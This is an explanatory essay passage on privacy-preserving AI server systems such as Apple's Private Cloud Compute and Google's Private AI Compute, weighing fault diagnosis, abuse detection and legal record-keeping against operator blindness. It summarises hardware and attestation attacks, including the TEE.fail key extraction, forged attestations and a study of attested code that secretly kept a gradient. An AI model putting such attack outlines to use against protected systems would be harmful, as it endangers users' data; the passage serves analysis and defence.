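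Google is adding persistent memory to Private AI Compute, which gives up part of the simplicity that makes these systems easy to reason about. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced the memory layer, and *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its aim as continuity across a person's devices. A restart can clear a fault in temporary memory, but a wrong note in persistent memory could produce bad answers for months. If the privacy design works, no engineer at Google could read the note to find the error.

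### Finding faults without access

If the insurer's provider ran a system like Apple's, its on-call engineer would have no prompts to request when the garbled answers began. She could first roll back to the previous release, which is already in the log, or send traffic to other servers. Either step might end the incident, but she would still have to find the fault.

An engineer with no way into the live system would look for a fault in a copy. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that runs the node software on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Anyone can boot a published release there, send it made-up prompts, and modify or debug the code. The copy runs demonstration models, and Apple adapted its kernel and start-up process for a virtual machine, so a fault that appears only with the full model or on particular hardware might not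 show up. Apple also plans to give researchers access to live nodes on Google Cloud in a research mode.

If the copy behaves normally, the engineer needs more evidence from production. She has to add a log field to the code, get it through a privacy review, and wait for a signed and logged release to reach the servers. If that takes two days and each new field has a one-in-three chance of explaining the fault, she will need three attempts on average, or six days, compared with perhaps 15 minutes for a break-glass session.

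Invented test prompts can miss rare faults. If one request in 100,000 goes wrong, it takes about 300,000 test requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault once. Sending that many is feasible, since Dittmar and colleagues sent Apple's servers more than 40,000 requests in about 20 hours of testing, and a company could send them far faster. But the 95 per cent figure holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones. If the fault occurs only with a scanned letter in two languages, and nobody thinks to include one in the tests, running more of them won't reveal it.

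*PCC*, a 2024 commentary from the security firm Trail of Bits, warned that if logs contain only operational figures, the team responsible for the model may not notice that people have started asking different kinds of questions and that its answers have got worse. Nothing crashes in such a case, and response times look normal. Apple could count broad categories of request inside the node and export the totals, though each new category would need the same review and release.

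Neither Apple nor Google has published how long its engineers take to diagnose faults this way. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's experience in 2025, when privacy controls much weaker than Apple's slowed the search for three bugs but did not prevent it. Apple has an easier job than most operators because it controls the devices, the servers and the features, and because a poor email summary is seldom urgent. A company whose customers connect their own agents and documents would have many more faults that it couldn't reproduce.

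### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing moves trust from the operator's staff to the hardware, and researchers keep finding ways to break the hardware's protections. In October 2025, a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory and its circuit board. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the researchers could infer secrets from the encrypted traffic. They extracted the keys that sign Intel attestations and showed that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's attestations.

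With such a key, an operator could run an ordinary server with a debugger attached and give clients a forged attestation for a protected server, with the debug bit clear.

Some attacks work without modifying the hardware. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that someone who controls the host could use to take over a confidential virtual machine. AMD issued fixes, and because attestations include firmware versions, a client can refuse machines without the fixes, but this doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

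Manufacturers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks like TEE.fail. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), published by the industry's association, the Confidential Computing Consortium, acknowledges that the technology doesn't protect against all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's security. If the operator owns the data centre, the operator's own staff provide that security.

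Apple assumes that a determined attacker might compromise a few machines, and tries to make that less useful. The attacker can't direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised node, and compromising many nodes would be expensive and conspicuous. This works well against an attacker who wants one dissident's messages, but less well against one who will accept any user's data.

When Private Cloud Compute runs on Google Cloud, Apple approves the software but doesn't control the building, and Google's staff can reach the machines but can't approve software for them. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. An order to Google alone couldn't get a logging feature added, but it might force Google to let someone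 attach equipment to the servers. Users' protection would then depend on the second manufacturer's attestation and on how hard the attack is to carry out.

### Trust in whoever signs the software

Apple's phones trust whatever Apple signs and logs. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested what that trust permits. They built a small imitation of the system with two versions of an image-processing program. One version processed a photograph and kept nothing, while the other also saved a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a model during training.

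Husain and Nguyen listed both versions in the log, ran 27 photographs through each, and had a client check the attestations. The client accepted both, and the two versions returned identical images, byte for byte. Husain and Nguyen then reconstructed the 64 × 64 pixel input almost perfectly from the saved gradient. The gradient was about 48 KB, the size of a 64 × 64 colour image stored at four bytes per number (64 × 64 × 3 × 4 = 49,152 bytes), so it was effectively another copy of the picture.

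The experiment shows that attestation identifies a program without establishing what the program does. It doesn't show that Apple keeps anything, and Husain and Nguyen don't suggest that it does. On a real node, code that kept a gradient would also need to get it out past the restricted logs and before the next restart. An inspector could look for that code.

Inspection is slow, however. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's published programs lack the labels that make such code readable. Its builds also aren't reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the source code Apple has released and check that the result matches what runs. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a harmful version could handle requests for three months before outsiders saw it. Apple does offer up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, which gives skilled people a reason to look.

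The released source code can also differ from what the servers do. The code includes a signature check for the tokens that authorize devices to use the service, but Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. "One-time" tokens worked between two and five times. None of this exposed anyone's prompts. After the researchers reported the problems, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

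The public log does prevent Apple from secretly using a special version of the server software to spy on one user, because the user's phone would refuse any version that isn't in the log. Apple would have to publish the spying version there and hope that nobody examined it. An ordinary provider could quickly make the same change on one server without publishing it.

### When someone has to read the conversation

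Providers also read prompts for reasons unrelated to debugging, such as finding customers who use models to write malware or plan violence. Microsoft has human reviewers for flagged prompts. InfoQ contrasts Apple's system with Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud, where Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement applies. Google and Apple are closing off access for some services, while Anthropic, which provides one of the most capable models, requires more access.

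The conflict is greatest when misuse is spread over many requests. Fifty questions about a company's network may each look harmless, and only someone who can connect them will notice the attack. Apple deliberately makes requests from one person hard to connect. It limits how many tokens a device can get. It also sends a second token inside each request so that it could act against abuse later, but Dittmar and colleagues report that it hasn't yet built the means to do so.

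A provider could run an automated abuse filter inside the protected server to refuse suspicious requests without revealing their contents to anyone. The filter would be hard to check. If it wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 10,000 legitimate ones, and no reviewer could read them to correct the filter. Users can report conversations themselves, but that doesn't help when the user is the attacker rather than the victim.

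Giving operators no break-glass access is probably a reasonable trade-off for Apple's current features, because a tool that summarises email gives an attacker little help. It would be much harder to defend for a model that can break into computer systems.

Harm is also hard to investigate when operators have no access to the system. If a man dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, his family and a coroner may want to know what it told him. The operator could give them little more than the software version, and the only transcript might be on a locked phone.

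Courts can also require companies to keep records. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. An operator that never kept any output would have nothing to preserve, but a court might try to make the operator release software that does keep it. In Apple's case, phones would accept that software if Apple signed and logged it, so the log would make the change visible but wouldn't stop it.

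A business that rents such a system can keep its own records. The insurer has the member's question before encrypting it and the answer after decrypting it, so it can store what its regulators require. It then needs its own approvals, access log and emergency override for those records, even though its provider no longer needs them for the prompts. Apple doesn't offer companies a way to keep such records of how employees use its built-in AI features. SimpleMDM, which sells software for managing Apple devices, notes that administrators can't report on staff use of AI through Private Cloud Compute or feed that activity into their security systems. A firm that has to record everything its staff send to an AI service may have to turn those features off.
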